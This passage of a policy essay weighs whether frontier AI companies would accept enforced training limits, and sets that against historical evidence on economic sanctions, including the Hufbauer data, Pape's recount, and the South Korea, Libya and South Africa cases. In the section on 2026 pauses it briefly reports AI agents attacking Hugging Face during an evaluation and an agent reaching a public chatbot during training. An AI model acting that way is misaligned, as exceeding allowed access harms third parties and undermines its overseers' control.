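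Neither company is offering to accept every limit. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and Altman made the same distinction in posts that Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reports. Their statements are therefore weak evidence of how the companies would respond to a decades-long halt like the one in the MIRI treaty. Amodei also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he wants tighter chip controls to prevent this. He seems willing to accept an American law that does not bind Chinese developers if something else holds them back.

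### Companies and governments that do not want a common limit

By contrast, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He may think that each company can judge for itself when to be careful. If so, a promise that rivals would be bound too would not persuade him to accept a limit. His position also affects the companies that do want a common limit, because one well-funded developer that carries on can keep p low for all of them.

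Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. His refusal makes the American government less likely to impose constraints on AI companies, so companies that asked it to bind them all could reasonably expect to wait. It doesn't show what constraints the companies would accept.

Washington instead offered them the White House Accord, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, and is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty, so f stays at zero. The auditors could still raise p if they gave each company reliable information about its rivals. Meta's signature shows only that it will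 accept a common commitment of this kind, not that it would accept slower development.

Companies also have commercial reasons to like a slowdown. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. If that is right, a joint pause would save every company money, making it more attractive even if no one became more worried about safety. A government seeking compliance could use that motive, but it would have to watch what the companies agreed to, since spending less would not necessarily make them safer.

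### The pauses of 2026

Both games predict that a developer will not pause alone. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back parts of their work without assurance that rivals would follow.

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* gives two causes. One was a security incident in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. The other was early findings suggesting that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for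 cyberattack capability in its safety framework.

In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, this time "at a real competitive cost," in its words. It did not say how long the pause lasted. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of incidents, including one in which an agent got access to a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had also stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects so engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

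Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It then postponed its next flagship model's pretraining, the long first stage of training that gives a model its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, with smaller-scale research continuing. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic wanted stronger security and better alignment before it trained the model, and moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work.

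No government seems to have ordered any of these pauses, but the US government had intervened earlier in the summer. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its capabilities. Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) notes that by August the White House was also planning to vet frontier models before their wide release. The companies may have slowed down partly to avoid stricter government restrictions.

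Employees were pressing them too. More than a thousand had signed the July letter, and the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, accusing the companies of racing towards superintelligence. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, which gives them some of the leverage of a chokepoint. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei describing a milder version of this pressure. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

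The timing suggests more strongly that the companies acted on their own judgement. OpenAI's pauses followed failures of its own systems, and Coxon resigned after the August pause. Anthropic delayed partly to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, whose theft would hurt Anthropic before anyone else. A short pause can be worth taking alone if it prevents a loss that would fall on the company itself. In the games' terms, pausing alone was worth more than racing in these cases. That is much less likely for a long pause that mostly benefits the public.

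Anthropic seems to have made a larger sacrifice when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the delay probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. The decision is consistent with Anthropic's revised scaling policy, since a company with a lead can give some of it up. A company that was not ahead might have released the model.

### Whether support for limits is cheap

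A company can endorse a law at little cost if it expects the law never to pass. The expected cost of the endorsement is the cost of the law multiplied by how much the endorsement raises the chance of passage. If a law would cost a developer $10 billion and its endorsement made passage one percentage point more likely, the endorsement would cost $100 million on average. A developer about to sell shares to the public could easily value the goodwill at more than that, even if it hoped the law would fail.

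The Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a good case for this suspicion. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to begin. It also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. Meanwhile, it released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models in November, shortly before its shares began trading. Anthropic had earlier pledged to slow down if every rival did the same, but the post dismisses this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep.

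The trust dilemma gives another reason to discount announcements. Even a developer that secretly intends to race has a reason to promise a pause, because its payoff is 3 if its rival pauses and 1 if its rival races. The rival can therefore learn nothing from the promise until somebody checks it.

Some of the evidence is harder to fake. Anthropic disclosed the pretraining delay in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, and Tech Trenches accepts for that reason that something did change. The company also let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, inspect internal data and interview staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive was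 calling for a slower pace. But Anthropic redacted much of the report, so outsiders can check only part of it.

METR's finding does not prove bad faith. Until its rivals agree to slow down, a company that would slow down only with them would likely keep going at full speed, just like a company that never meant to slow down.

OpenAI's attempt at openness is less convincing. It published its models' perplexity scores over time as a possible basis for shared thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The figures come from OpenAI's internal code, and InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify them. Pachocki has acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

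The details of Amodei's legislative proposal are somewhat better evidence. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further, and says compliance should not protect companies from liability for harm. A company that wanted only a weak law could have asked for both protections. A harder test may come after the new Congress convenes in January 2027, because a company that supports a limit in principle may still lobby against a particular bill once it has a real chance of passing.

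### How large the penalty would have to be

Anthropic's and OpenAI's conduct fits fairly well with the view that they would accept testing, outside evaluators and delays of a few months if their rivals did too. It doesn't establish that either would keep to such limits without enforcement. No one has yet seen what either company does when a rival has verifiably stopped and it could take the lead by continuing.

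Uncertainty about the companies' payoffs may matter less than the position of the most reluctant developer. Suppose one company has the payoffs of the trust dilemma and its rival has those of the prisoner's dilemma. Without a penalty, the rival races, so the willing company races too. A penalty above 2 for racing makes the rival pause, and the willing company then pauses without needing a penalty of its own. If the rival prefers a joint race to a joint pause, the penalty has to be larger. For example, if the rival's payoffs are 5 for racing alone, 3 for a joint race, 1 for a joint pause and 0 for pausing alone, the penalty would have to exceed 4.

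The willing company's good faith makes enforcement easier, because the government can concentrate on the companies that hold out and may have help from the willing ones in writing the rule and detecting violations. But it does not reduce any of the figures above. A government that set its penalty by what Anthropic and OpenAI say they would accept could easily set it too low for Meta.

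## How often sanctions obtain what they demand

A government choosing a penalty for a reluctant AI developer could consult the record on sanctions between states, which is the longest there is on how often such penalties work. Scholars have been collecting and scoring these cases since the 1980s. Their estimates of the success rate range from about 4 percent to more than half, mainly because they count different cases and differ in how much of the outcome they credit to sanctions.

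### The Hufbauer data and Pape's recount

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott published one of the first large datasets of sanctions in 1985, with 103 cases. By the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), they had 174, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to a threat against Ecuador in 2000. They wrote a history of each case, covering the sender's goals, the target's response, the attitudes of other countries and the economic costs.

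They also gave each case two scores from 1 to 4. The policy score is 1 for a failed outcome, 2 for an unclear one, 3 for a somewhat successful one and 4 for a successful one. The contribution score is 1 if the sanctions did not help at all, 2 if their contribution was minor, 3 if it was modest and 4 if it was significant. They multiplied the two scores and counted a product of 9 or more out of 16 as a success.

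A case can reach the cutoff of 9 only if both scores are at least 3. If the sender got everything it wanted with minor help from sanctions, the case scores 4 × 2 = 8 and doesn't count. If the sender got part of what it wanted with modest help, the case scores 3 × 3 = 9 and counts. An essay in Cato Unbound defends this cutoff on the grounds that total victory is rare in diplomacy.

By this measure, about a third of the cases in the 1990 edition (40 of 115) were successes. EconoFact gives a rate of 34 percent for more than 200 cases up to the early 2000s. The National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) reports that optimists and sceptics both cited the study in their favour. Optimists pointed out that a third was more than sceptics had claimed, while sceptics questioned the method.

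In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Robert Pape (1997) re-examined the 40 cases, out of 115, that had been counted as successes. He counted a case only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the concession came after the sender had threatened or imposed sanctions, and no other explanation for it was more credible. Five cases met these criteria, about 4 percent of the 115.

Pape concluded that force had decided 18 of the other 35 cases. In one of those 18, Indian troops had conquered the target in four days, and in five others a foreign-sponsored coup had overthrown the government. In eight of the 35, the target had made no meaningful concession. Six were trade disputes, which Pape excludes because the target is only deciding which option would make it richer. He could not reach a conclusion on the remaining three.

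The cases Pape attributes to force affect the result most. Restoring them alone would raise the success rate to 20 percent, while restoring both the trade disputes and the unsettled cases would raise it to only 12 percent. The force cases also explain a surprising finding in the 1990 edition, that sanctions had the highest success rate, 11 out of 21, when they aimed to destabilise a government. Pape attributes 9 of those 11 successes to force, but only one of the 17 successes that involved modest demands.

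Pape re-examined only the claimed successes, so his recount could lower the success rate but not raise it. Elliott replied that the original study was about whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it. Pape defended his conclusion in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998).

Pape would classify a case involving both sanctions and a military threat differently from Hufbauer and his colleagues. Suppose a target would lose 10 units by meeting a demand. If it refused, it would lose 4 from sanctions and an expected 7 from the military threat. Neither pressure is enough alone, but together they are. If the target gave way soon after the military threat, Pape would credit force, while Hufbauer and his colleagues could credit the sanctions with a contribution. Pape's success rate is more useful to a sender that has only sanctions, but it probably understates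 what sanctions add when a sender has other means of pressure.

### What senders report

The Global Sanctions Database, the collection of 1,547 cases that Felbermayr and colleagues used, relies on senders' own accounts. Its compilers take each sender's aims from official documents and use the sender's announcements to classify the outcome as a total success, partial success, negotiated settlement or failure. A government that lifts sanctions after many years may prefer to announce a success, and Felbermayr and colleagues caution that its aims may have changed by then. The database also has no separate score for how much the sanctions contributed to the outcome, so a case in which the target would have changed course anyway can count as a success.

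The largest group is the 455 cases in which the sender said it was defending human rights. The shares below are approximate, and the case numbers are calculated from them.

| Outcome | Cases | Share of all 455 | Share of the 273 that ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in force | 182 | 40% | – |
| Total or partial success | 182 | 40% | 67% |
| Negotiated settlement | 23 | 5% | 8% |
| Failure | 68 | 15% | 25% |

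Sanctions have succeeded in 40 percent of all cases and two thirds of those that have ended. The overall rate would stay at 40 percent if none of the continuing cases succeeded and rise to 80 percent if all of them did. The two-thirds rate would be a good forecast only if the continuing cases resembled the finished ones, which is doubtful. Some continue only because they are new, since 95 percent of the sanctions that began in the 2020s are still in force. But so are about 5 percent of those from the 1950s, and a sanction that has failed to move its target for seventy years is unlikely to succeed.

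Sanctions are less successful, and often fail, when they aim to destabilise a government. They are better at preventing wars than ending them. Among aims unrelated to security, demands to change a specific policy fail most often. A demand that a government regulate its AI laboratories would probably fall into this category, which includes both small and large demands. EconoFact reports that modest demands succeed more often than attempts to change a regime or weaken a country's military.

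Sanctions over human rights may seem more successful than they are because their success is judged partly from senders' statements. In *The Effects of Economic Sanctions*, Djankov and Su (2024) instead used measures of conditions inside the target country, such as an index of civil liberties and the number of deaths in conflict. They conclude that sanctions over human rights tend to fail, while those meant to prevent or end wars have a deterrent effect, nearly the reverse of the pattern in senders' statements.

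Djankov and Su's regressions support only part of that conclusion. They scaled every measure so that higher values mean better conditions, but sanctions aimed at ending wars and sanctions over human rights are both associated with lower values. Both results could arise because senders choose countries that are already in trouble. A national index could also miss a narrow concession, such as the release of a few prisoners. The study gives good reason to distrust senders' claims, but it doesn't provide a more accurate estimate of the success rate.

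### Threats that never became sanctions

These figures mostly describe sanctions that were actually imposed. A target that expects to give in to sanctions can avoid the damage by giving in to the threat, so there is no sanction to count. Because of this selection effect, the data overrepresent stubborn targets.

Suppose a sender makes demands of 100 governments, and 50 of them would rather comply than live under sanctions. Forty of those comply when they hear the threat. The other 10 think the sender is bluffing, so they refuse, as do the 50 that would never comply. The sender then sanctions all 60, and the 10 comply. A dataset of imposed sanctions would show 10 successes in 60 cases, or 17 percent, although the sender got what it wanted from half of the governments.

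Before scholars had large datasets, they made a cruder version of this mistake by studying a few famous cases, such as the American embargo on Cuba. Those cases had become famous because they dragged on without success.

Since the 1990s, a country has been more likely to sanction another if its own economy is much larger, but before the 1970s there was no such tendency. Felbermayr and colleagues suspect that small countries used to give in when a large one threatened them, but that growing world trade made it easier for them to do business elsewhere. They became more willing to ignore threats, so large countries had to carry them out more often. If they are right, a lack of substitutes matters when sanctions are threatened as well as when they are imposed.

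Political scientists built another dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), to capture these cases. Felbermayr and colleagues report that targets changed their policies in more than half of its cases when threats and sanctions are counted together, and in around a quarter of the cases where sanctions took effect. If both figures use the same definition of success, threats that never led to sanctions must have worked well over half the time.

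Threats worked better when they were precise, when the target expected a high cost, and when people inside the target country could influence its policy. The finding on precision fits Schelling's advice to specify how much compliance is enough. In a review of the research, *When Do Imposed Economic Sanctions Work?* (2019), Dursun Peksen also finds that threats tend to be more effective than imposed sanctions.

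Even TIES is incomplete, because it mostly covers explicit, public threats. Governments also make threats in private, and some targets give way without being threatened. For example, some governments have probably decided against a nuclear test because they expected sanctions. Leaving out such cases makes sanctions look less effective than they are. But senders may choose to threaten targets they expect to give way, which would make threats look more effective than they would be against other targets.

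The selection effect also gives a sender a reason to impose sanctions that it expects to fail. If it never carries out its threats, others will soon stop believing them. Felbermayr and colleagues think this helps explain why governments increasingly use sanctions despite their modest record. A government that penalised a defiant AI developer might win no concessions from it but still persuade other developers to comply.

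### What makes success more likely

Because an average is little help in identifying which targets are likely to give way, scholars compare cases statistically. In *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions*, Demena and van Bergeijk (2025) combined 334 estimates from 37 studies published between 1985 and 2018. They looked at how much the sender and target had traded before the sanctions, how good their relations had been, and how long the sanctions lasted.

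They first tested whether journals had favoured striking results. A small or noisy study produces an estimate with a large standard error, the usual measure of its uncertainty, so it needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. If journals mostly publish significant results, the noisiest published studies will report the largest effects. Demena and van Bergeijk therefore fitted the equation

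estimated effect = β₀ + β₁ × standard error

Without publication bias, β₁ should be zero. β₀ is the effect that a perfectly precise study would find. All three factors showed bias, ranging from modest to substantial, so the published studies overstate the effects.

They then tested which of up to 27 study features, such as the data, the statistical method and the authors' discipline, explained the differences. Finally, they predicted the result of a study with the features they considered good practice. In the table, a positive number means the factor makes success more likely.

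| Factor | Average of published estimates | Range | Prediction after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| More trade before the sanctions | −0.203 | −10.67 to 3.05 | 0.111 |
| Better relations before the sanctions | 0.400 | −0.758 to 1.67 | 0.695 |
| Longer sanctions | −0.440 | −1.94 to 0.49 | −0.012 |

The result for relations is the most convincing because it is positive before and after the corrections. It also agrees with Drezner's argument that allies concede more than rivals do. The predicted study uses a logit model, in which effects multiply the odds of success, and places relations on a scale from hostile through neutral to cordial. The predicted effect of 0.695 means that one step toward cordial roughly doubles the odds. A sender with a one in three chance of success against a hostile target would have an even chance against a neutral one. This is only a rough guide because the prediction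 draws on studies that used different models and scales.

The result for trade is much less certain. The average published estimate is negative, and the effect becomes positive only after the corrections. A positive effect makes sense, since a sender has little to withhold from a country it hardly trades with. But it only weakly supports the view that substitutes determine whether sanctions succeed, because the volume of trade doesn't show how easily the target could replace it.

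Demena and van Bergeijk infer from the result for duration that sanctions should be quick and unexpected. But they measured how long sanctions lasted, not how suddenly the sanctions began. Sanctions that work tend to end early because the sender lifts them, so short sanctions would succeed more often even if speed made no difference. The effect of duration is also close to zero after the corrections.

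The studies disagree widely. Even those in leading journals report significant effects in opposite directions, and many find no effect. Among estimates for trade, about 74 percent of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Studies using the TIES data find smaller effects than those using the Hufbauer data, and researchers at American institutions tend to report larger effects.

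The 37 studies are also not independent tests, because about 84 percent of the estimates for duration and 69 percent of those for relations come from editions of the Hufbauer data. An error in scoring those cases could therefore appear in many studies at once. *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"* (Drury, 1998) reanalysed the Hufbauer data with a different statistical method and found that most of the relationships behind the policy advice drawn from those data were not significant.

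### Targeted and multilateral sanctions

Senders increasingly aim sanctions at particular people, companies or sectors instead of a whole economy. Complete trade embargoes affected about 3 percent of all pairs of countries in the early 1990s, but have affected less than 0.1 percent since 2003. Targeted sanctions spare ordinary people and cost the sender less, but there is no agreement on whether they work better.

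In *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019), published by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Peksen puts the success rate at about 40 percent for conventional trade and financial sanctions and about 20 percent for most targeted ones. Felbermayr and colleagues, however, cite research from 2002 that found targeted sanctions usually did better than broad ones, and more recent evidence that complete trade embargoes are more effective than partial ones.

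Differences in how sanctions are used could explain part of the conflict. Targeted sanctions cost a government little to impose, so it can use them to show disapproval even when it has little hope of a concession. It also has little reason to lift them, and Felbermayr and colleagues note that financial and travel sanctions are less likely to end than other kinds. A low success rate might therefore result more from hopeless cases than from the weakness of the sanctions themselves. Targeted sanctions may also restrict something that has little to do with the demand, as when a travel ban falls on an official who has no say over the policy.

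*International Sanctions against Violent Actors* (Peksen, 2022) describes a study of African civil wars between 1989 and 2005, which found that arms embargoes reduced battle deaths while economic sanctions increased them. The embargoes deprived fighters of weapons, so they could reduce the killing without persuading anyone to stop. This is better evidence for denying a developer chips than for using access to chips to extract a promise from it.

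Sanctions from several countries at once generally do more economic damage than sanctions from one. Djankov and Su cite an estimate that multilateral sanctions cut the target's annual growth by more than two percentage points, compared with one point or less for American sanctions alone. But they also cite a study of more than a thousand cases that found an income loss of only 0.39 percent and no lasting effect.

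It is less clear whether the extra damage produces more concessions. A coalition leaves the target with fewer alternative partners, but its members may disagree about the demand or trade with the target despite the sanctions. Drury found that cooperation between senders lowered the chance of success only when no international organisation was involved. An organisation may make the difference by monitoring members and discouraging them from defecting. Senders may also seek allies more often for their hardest cases, which would make coalitions look less effective than they are.

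Demena and van Bergeijk's regressions show that studies which take multilateral cooperation into account report different effects for trade, relations and duration. They overstate this finding when they list cooperation among the factors that reduce success, because it describes how researchers' choices affect their results, not how coalitions perform.

### Applying the averages to a great power or a company

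These rates are poor guides to whether a particular demand will succeed, especially when the target is very large. Senders are usually larger than their targets, so the data contain few attempts to coerce a great power. The 40 successes in the 1990 Hufbauer data include none against China and only one against the United States, the Arab oil embargo of 1973. Pape did not count the embargo as a success because Washington had refused to change its policy towards Israel.

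The findings about what makes sanctions more likely to succeed are also mixed for the United States and China. Their heavy trade with each other should help the country imposing sanctions, but their rivalry should hurt its chances. The estimates for trade and relations use different scales, so comparing them directly wouldn't show which matters more.

Both the Hufbauer data and the Global Sanctions Database record disputes in which the target is a country. Companies rarely appear in this literature, and mostly when a government punishes them for helping a target, as when the French bank BNP Paribas paid $8.9 billion for processing payments for countries under American sanctions. The databases don't record whether such penalties change what companies do. Peksen's review criticizes a similar gap in research on armed groups and other targets that are not states.

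Pape excluded trade disputes, but they may be a closer comparison for a company deciding whether to accept safety tests. He argues that a state in a trade dispute chooses whatever will make it richer, whereas a state under sanctions asks whether its political goal is worth the economic loss. The company is probably more like a state in a trade dispute, unless its leaders believe they have a mission to build the technology before anyone else. Pape describes economic pressure in trade negotiations as routine but doesn't estimate how often it succeeds.

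Which success rate applies also depends on the stage of the dispute. Before a government has made a credible threat, the TIES figure of more than half is more relevant, if it is reliable. Once the target has refused to give in to the threat, it is probably one of the more stubborn targets, so the lower rates for imposed sanctions apply.

The size of the demand may matter most. In 12 of the 17 cases with modest demands listed as successes in the 1990 Hufbauer data, the target lost less than 1 percent of its national income. Pape disputes many of these successes, but they are what one would expect if small demands need only small penalties. These cases provide almost no evidence about what it would take to obtain a halt in AI training.

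In the Hufbauer data, a sender can also count as successful when it gets only part of what it wants. Partial success would be much less useful if the demand were for a halt to dangerous training runs than if it were for incident reports. Reports on half of a developer's models would still be useful, but a developer that stopped half of its dangerous training runs could do as much harm with the other half.

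## States that gave way and states that did not

The averages leave out what each target stood to lose, what alternatives it had and what the sender promised in return, so this section looks at six individual disputes. They range from two American allies that dropped their nuclear weapons programmes to Russia, which has kept fighting in Ukraine through nearly five years of sanctions.

### Two allies and their protector

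During the 1970s the United States discovered that South Korea and Taiwan, which it had promised to defend, were secretly working on nuclear weapons. South Korea had started because it doubted the promise. Hersman and Peters's *Nuclear U-Turns* traces South Korea's interest in nuclear weapons to 1969, when President Nixon said that Asian allies should do more to defend themselves. The United States then withdrew 24,000 troops from South Korea, and a secret government committee there recommended building a bomb. In 1975 France agreed to sell South Korea a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel.

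Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, threatened to withdraw all remaining American troops. Officials also hinted at economic pressure, which South Korea could hardly have withstood, since the United States was its largest trading partner and held billions of dollars of its debt. The United States meanwhile persuaded France to cancel the sale, so it was denying South Korea the means to build a bomb as well as threatening it. South Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and ended the programme the following year.

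The American promise of protection made S enormous and V fairly small in the inequality r × q × S > V + R. The threat to withdraw it was frightening because no other country could have replaced the American army. South Korea could tolerate the demand because it wanted a bomb in case the Americans left, so if they stayed, it could give up the bomb without losing much security.

Jimmy Carter upset this bargain in his 1976 presidential campaign by promising to remove all American ground troops and nuclear weapons from South Korea. If the troops were leaving anyway, South Korea could no longer keep them by complying, and r fell close to zero. In May 1977 the South Korean government said it would forgo a nuclear arsenal only if Carter changed his mind, and it restarted its work on weapon design. It slowed that work after he backed down in 1978. Small experiments continued until 1982, and in 2000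 South Korean scientists enriched a small amount of uranium to 77 percent.

Taiwan began its nuclear weapons programme in 1967, three years after China's first nuclear test. In 1976 the United States threatened to cut off the fuel for Taiwan's reactors and hinted that it might stop selling Taiwan weapons and weaken its security guarantee. Taiwan had lost its seat at the United Nations to China five years earlier and had nobody else to protect it. It dismantled its reprocessing facilities, returned American plutonium and gave the United States control of its used fuel. In 1987 it began building new facilities, but American intelligence soon noticed, and Taiwan gave way a second time after its president died in 1988.

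In 2006, Hersman and Peters asked a panel of experts which of 15 factors had mattered most. The panel put the American security guarantee first for South Korea. For Taiwan it put foreign pressure first and the guarantee second, perhaps because the United States was by then moving closer to China and the guarantee was worth less. The panel made these judgements long afterwards, but they fit the course of events. Neither threat could have worked sooner, because the United States took about four years to discover South Korea's programme and nine to discover Taiwan's.

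Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that a selection effect hides most of the successes of these sanctions. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions against countries seeking nuclear weapons credible. Since then, he finds, sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way but have deterred other countries from starting them. Governments that depended on the United States for trade and security did not seek nuclear weapons, so the only ones that did were isolated regimes with little to lose.

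Miller supports this with statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000 and the histories of South Korea and Taiwan. But a country under American protection also has less need for nuclear weapons, so it might not have sought them even if nobody had threatened it. Taiwan's second retreat also counts somewhat against his claim about programmes already under way, although the United States stopped that programme early. If Miller is right, a government that wants to limit AI training should make its threat before a developer or a rival state has built the data centres.

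### Libya

In December 2003, Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that it would dismantle Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and let inspectors watch. It had little reason to trust the governments to which it made this concession.

The United States banned nearly all trade with Libya in 1986. In 1992, the UN Security Council banned flights and arms sales to make Libya hand over two men suspected of bombing an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. In 1993, it also froze some assets and banned sales of certain oil equipment. Libya could still sell oil to Europe, but it struggled to get the investment and technology that its ageing oilfields needed. It handed over the suspects in 1999, and the Council suspended its sanctions at once. The Council lifted them for good in 2003, after Libya accepted responsibility for the bombing and agreed to compensate the victims' families.

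By the time its weapons became the main obstacle to ending American sanctions, Libya had already met one demand, and the penalty for it had been lifted. That probably raised Libya's estimate of r more than any promise could have. Libyan officials approached British intelligence in March 2003 and then held nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. The secrecy made it easier for Gaddafi to present the result as his own decision. The two governments also made it fairly clear that he could stay in power, which the United States was not offering Saddam Hussein.

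V was also smaller than it looks, because Libya had bought uranium enrichment equipment but had made little progress with it. Many of the parts were still in their crates.

Participants disagree about why Gaddafi gave up his weapons programmes. Members of the Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq, which began within days of Libya's approach. In October 2003 the United States and its partners also intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which showed Gaddafi that they knew about his nuclear programme. Martin Indyk, an American diplomat who had dealt with Libya under President Clinton, wrote in 2004 that Libyan officials had offered to surrender the programmes in 1999, when nobody was threatening to invade. These accounts could both be right, because sanctions and the wish to end Libya's isolation may explain why Gaddafi was willing to trade the weapons away, while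 the invasion may explain why he did it in 2003.

The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Five years later, NATO aircraft bombed Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him. NATO intervened because he was attacking the uprising and did not break a promise about weapons, but other governments noticed that he could no longer deter it. North Korea's foreign ministry said in March 2011 that the Americans had coaxed Libya into disarming and then attacked it. A target that shares this view will assign a high value to R, whatever the next sender says.

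### South Africa

The demand that South Africa's white government end apartheid was far larger than the demands on Libya or South Korea, since full compliance meant giving up control of the state. A 1987 poll cited in *Great expectations* (Giliomee, 2008) found that only 3 percent of Afrikaners and 11 percent of white English speakers favoured a single mixed parliament under majority control. President P. W. Botha believed that the Soviet Union was using the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, to bring South Africa under its influence.

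For years South Africa managed to replace what foreign governments withheld. The UN called for an arms embargo in 1963 and made it binding in 1977, and South Africa built its own arms industry. Arab oil producers stopped selling oil to South Africa in 1973, but Iran kept supplying it until the 1979 revolution. After that, South Africa bought oil through middlemen at inflated prices and made fuel from coal.

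South Africa was vulnerable when foreign banks stopped lending. About two thirds of its foreign debt was short-term, according to the Mail & Guardian, so it had to keep borrowing to repay what fell due. *The Political Economy of Financial Sanctions* notes that the US Congress had blocked loans from the International Monetary Fund since 1983. In mid-1985, during an uprising in the black townships and a state of emergency, the American bank Chase Manhattan refused to renew its loans, and others followed. Stemmet and Barnard write that Chase no longer thought the country was worth the trouble, even if its own clients there were reliable. South Africa froze repayments on about $14 billion of debt. Several banks refused to negotiate with it directly for political reasons, so a Swiss central banker had to mediate, according to Stellenbosch University.

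Botha first responded with defiance. Foreign governments expected his speech on 15 August 1985 to contain bold reforms, but he presented himself as the leader of a minority that would fight to the end. Giliomee says the speech set off a massive outflow of capital and brought further sanctions. He also suggests that Botha, shocked by this reaction, may then have announced a package of reforms to limit the damage. The government did make a real concession in 1986 by abolishing the pass laws, which restricted where black people could live and work, but it left white rule in place.

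In 1986 Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto. The Act banned new American loans and investment, as well as imports of South African coal, uranium, textiles, steel and farm products. It also listed five conditions for ending the sanctions, including the release of Nelson Mandela, the legalisation of banned parties and the start of negotiations in good faith. None required majority rule in advance, so the South African government could win relief without first taking the step it feared most.

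The lack of credit did more damage than the lost trade. GAO's *South Africa* (1990), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, explains that a developing economy normally borrows to import more than it exports, which lets it buy machinery. South Africa had to export more than it imported to repay its debts. At least $10.8 billion left the country between January 1985 and June 1989, and the economy grew by an average of 1.5 percent a year, more slowly than the population. Hirsch (1989) quotes the chairman of Anglo American, the country's dominant mining company, complaining in 1988 that repayments were taking money that would otherwise have gone into production.

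Opponents of sanctions looked at trade and saw little effect. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Sanctions on South Africa* reported that most producers had found new markets and that departing American companies had sold their factories cheaply to local businessmen. Reason's *Did Economic Sanctions Help End Apartheid in South Africa?* quotes the economist Thomas Hazlett, who says that growth accelerated after the American and European sanctions of 1986. This is a good argument against the trade sanctions, but not against the credit squeeze, which began a year earlier and had already depressed the economy when Hazlett's comparison starts.

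Hazlett thinks that the collapse of communism ended apartheid. The timing gives him some support, since F. W. de Klerk, who had replaced Botha, legalised the ANC and released Mandela in February 1990, three months after the Berlin Wall fell. Without Soviet backing, the ANC looked much less threatening to white voters, so V fell sharply. Internal resistance also mattered, because it had made the townships hard to govern and frightened the banks in the first place. But Giliomee notes that the ruling party's leaders considered negotiating only towards the end of the 1980s, once they had largely crushed the uprising and could bargain from a stronger position.

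When Mandela was asked in 1993 whether sanctions had helped to end apartheid, he said there was "no doubt," according to WHYY's *Mandela’s South Africa makes case for potency of economic sanctions*. He had long campaigned for sanctions, so he was not a neutral judge. The shortage of credit probably made white rule steadily more expensive, and the end of the Cold War probably made giving it up less frightening. Historians can't observe what would have happened without either one, and de Klerk's decision came five years after the debt crisis.

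The banks also illustrate a weakness of private pressure. No one could promise South Africa that banks would lend to it again if it complied, because that depended on hundreds of separate decisions about risk. Financial experts told GAO that lenders would wait to see how stable a post-apartheid government was before lending again. The same weakness may matter for investors' campaigns against AI companies.

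### North Korea

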